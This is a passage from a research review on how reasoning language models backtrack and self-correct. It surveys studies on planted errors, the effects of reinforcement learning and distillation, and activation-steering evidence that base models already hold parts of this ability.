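The first two columns differ only in the added word, so the word caused the benefit. This also suggests that these models could already repair the errors and mainly lacked the tendency to stop and check for them. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) likewise found some recovery from planted errors in every model it tested, but only DeepSeek-R1 recovered without a meaningful loss of accuracy.

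Backtracking can also help with questions that have a tempting wrong answer. For example, 6 + 3 in base 7 is 12, but a model may give the more familiar base-10 answer, 9. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), models trained on a mixture of direct and backtracking solutions usually answered such questions directly. Starting the response with a word such as "Okay" triggered the backtracking style and improved performance by up to 60%. The same style made performance worse on factual questions. The opening word changes the whole response, including its length, so the benefit may not come from backtracking alone.

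*Thought Anchors* (2025) measured how much each sentence in a solution influenced the final answer by generating many alternative continuations. Sentences that made plans or dealt with uncertainty, a category that includes backtracking, had more influence than sentences that carried out calculations. This suggests that at least some backtracking affects the answer, although an influential sentence can also lead the model to a wrong one.

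A model can revise its answer without writing any text, and these revisions can accompany better answers. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model that reasons in its activations before answering multiple-choice questions. In 32% of cases, it favoured one answer for at least three steps and then settled on another. Its accuracy was 34% higher in those cases. In 72% of the reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the model was rejecting superficial matches rather than switching at random.

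These results can be reconciled with the suppression experiments. Backtracking has a large effect when researchers plant an error or choose a question with a tempting wrong answer. On standard mathematics tests, strong models make fewer errors that they can notice, so backtracking has a smaller effect.

### Training mostly improves the first answer

Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. Both had already learned to reflect by training on other models' reasoning. In the 7-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of first answers by 7.7 points and the contribution of later reflections by 0.1 points. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3 points. Reinforcement learning made these models better at solving problems, but hardly any better at correcting an answer they had already completed.

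Imitation had a similar effect. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct solutions cut off after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, keeping the total amount of text constant. Training on solutions with six candidate answers gave accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on solutions with one, and 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. Kang and colleagues suggest that a solution with several reflections shows the model more ways to approach a problem.

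They also varied the share of examples that contained a successful correction, from none to all. The chance that a wrong candidate answer would lead to a right one stayed at about 5% for Llama and 4% for Qwen. Including more corrections did not make these models correct more of their mistakes, although both could already learn the general style from the other examples.

Self-correction may still contribute to training before a model's first answers improve. *FAPO* (2025) reports that models relied on self-corrected solutions early in reinforcement learning, which earned rewards on problems they could not yet solve directly. The paper's method then favours solutions without errors, and responses became shorter as training continued. A final model that rarely corrects itself could therefore have gained some of its skill from earlier corrections.

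Reinforcement learning can also leave the amount of backtracking nearly unchanged while changing in which attempts it occurs. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), researchers gave a model 80 physics problems, with 100 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning barely changed the average length of its responses or their average number of backtracks, but the model backtracked more in correct attempts and less in incorrect ones. Supervised fine-tuning reduced backtracking in both.

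The paper interprets this as a shift of effort towards problems the model can solve. A simpler possibility is that the trained model now solves some harder problems, so the long, backtracking-heavy attempts at them move from the incorrect group to the correct one. This would change the averages even if the model backtracked as often on each problem as before.

### Which parts were already in the base model

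Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the origins of backtracking in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. They compared this base model with a distilled version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's reasoning. They ran both models on the same reasoning text and recorded the activations about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack. For each model, they subtracted the average activations over the whole text from these activations to get a direction.

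The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74 (1 would mean they were identical). Adding the base model's direction to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, and this worked almost as well as adding the distilled model's own direction. Adding either direction to the base model produced no backtracking. The base model evidently represents something relevant to backtracking but does not use it to backtrack.

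Ward and colleagues could not identify exactly what the direction represents, though it does more than make the word "wait" more likely. It is active in much of the text, often where no backtracking follows, so it is probably one of several signals that contribute to backtracking. The study covers only one pair of models, and the second learned by imitating reasoning traces, with no reinforcement learning of its own. The result shows that fine-tuning can put an existing representation to a new use, but it does not show whether reinforcement learning does the same.

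*Backtracking is Decorative* addresses reinforcement learning directly. In one model, it traces backtracking to four parts:

- a sensor
- an evaluator, which represents whether the solution is on the right track
- a gate, which combines the signals from the sensor and the evaluator
- an output stage, which produces the word that announces the change

The base model already has the sensor, the evaluator and the output stage, and reinforcement learning adds the gate. The way the gate combines its two inputs varies between subjects. The researchers correctly predicted the direction of the effect in every subject they tested. The gate is spread across many dimensions of the activations, so steering along a few directions cannot reproduce it.

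A missing gate would also explain why Ward and colleagues could not make their base model backtrack. This explanation is tentative because their other model learned by imitation, and because *Backtracking is Decorative* maps the full set of parts in only one model. Other work supports the more basic point that the model decides to backtrack before it writes "wait". *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (Troitskii, Pal and colleagues, 2025) identifies features in the activations before "wait" that make the word more or less likely. Some led the model to start again, and others led it to double-check or recall a fact.

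Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested a broader version of the same idea by making a base model imitate its trained counterpart:

1. They sorted the trained model's sentences into 5 to 15 types of reasoning, based on its activations.
2. For each type, they found a direction that pushes the base model towards that kind of reasoning.
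3. The base model then wrote a solution while the trained model read along. Wherever the two disagreed about the next token, the trained model's activations determined which direction to add.

Steering the base model closed an average of about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and trained versions for four models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% for four distilled models. With Qwen2.5-32B on MATH-500, the base model scored 61.1%, the steered base model 81.8% and the model trained by reinforcement learning 95.8%. Steering in random directions made the base model worse. Choosing the type of reasoning at random reduced the share of the gap closed from about 77% to between 20% and 28% in the two models tested.

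Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, whereas distillation adds or changes abilities. But their method relies heavily on the trained model, which determines where to intervene and which direction to use. They also fitted the directions to its choice of tokens. The low figure for distilled models could mean only that the method failed to find the right directions for them.

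Their result is only weak evidence about backtracking in particular, because the types cover every kind of reasoning. The models trained by reinforcement learning all came from the Open-Reasoner-Zero family, whose 32-billion-parameter model almost never wrote "wait" in Kou and colleagues' study. In this family, reinforcement learning seems to have organised existing skills while the models wrote hardly any of the usual signs of reconsideration.

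Reinforcement learning may teach a model to stop when it is confident in an answer and to keep checking when it is not, which could be what the gate does. Cheng and colleagues measured how strongly each model's activations pointed in the direction of high confidence at a proposed answer, and whether the model then stopped. The correlation was 0.49 for Olmo 3 and 0.64 for Qwen 3, which both had reinforcement learning, but zero for the distilled model. These models also differ in their pretraining and fine-tuning data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the reward. Cheng and colleagues propose following the direction through successive training stages, which would show whether the link to stopping strengthens during reinforcement learning or exists before it begins.
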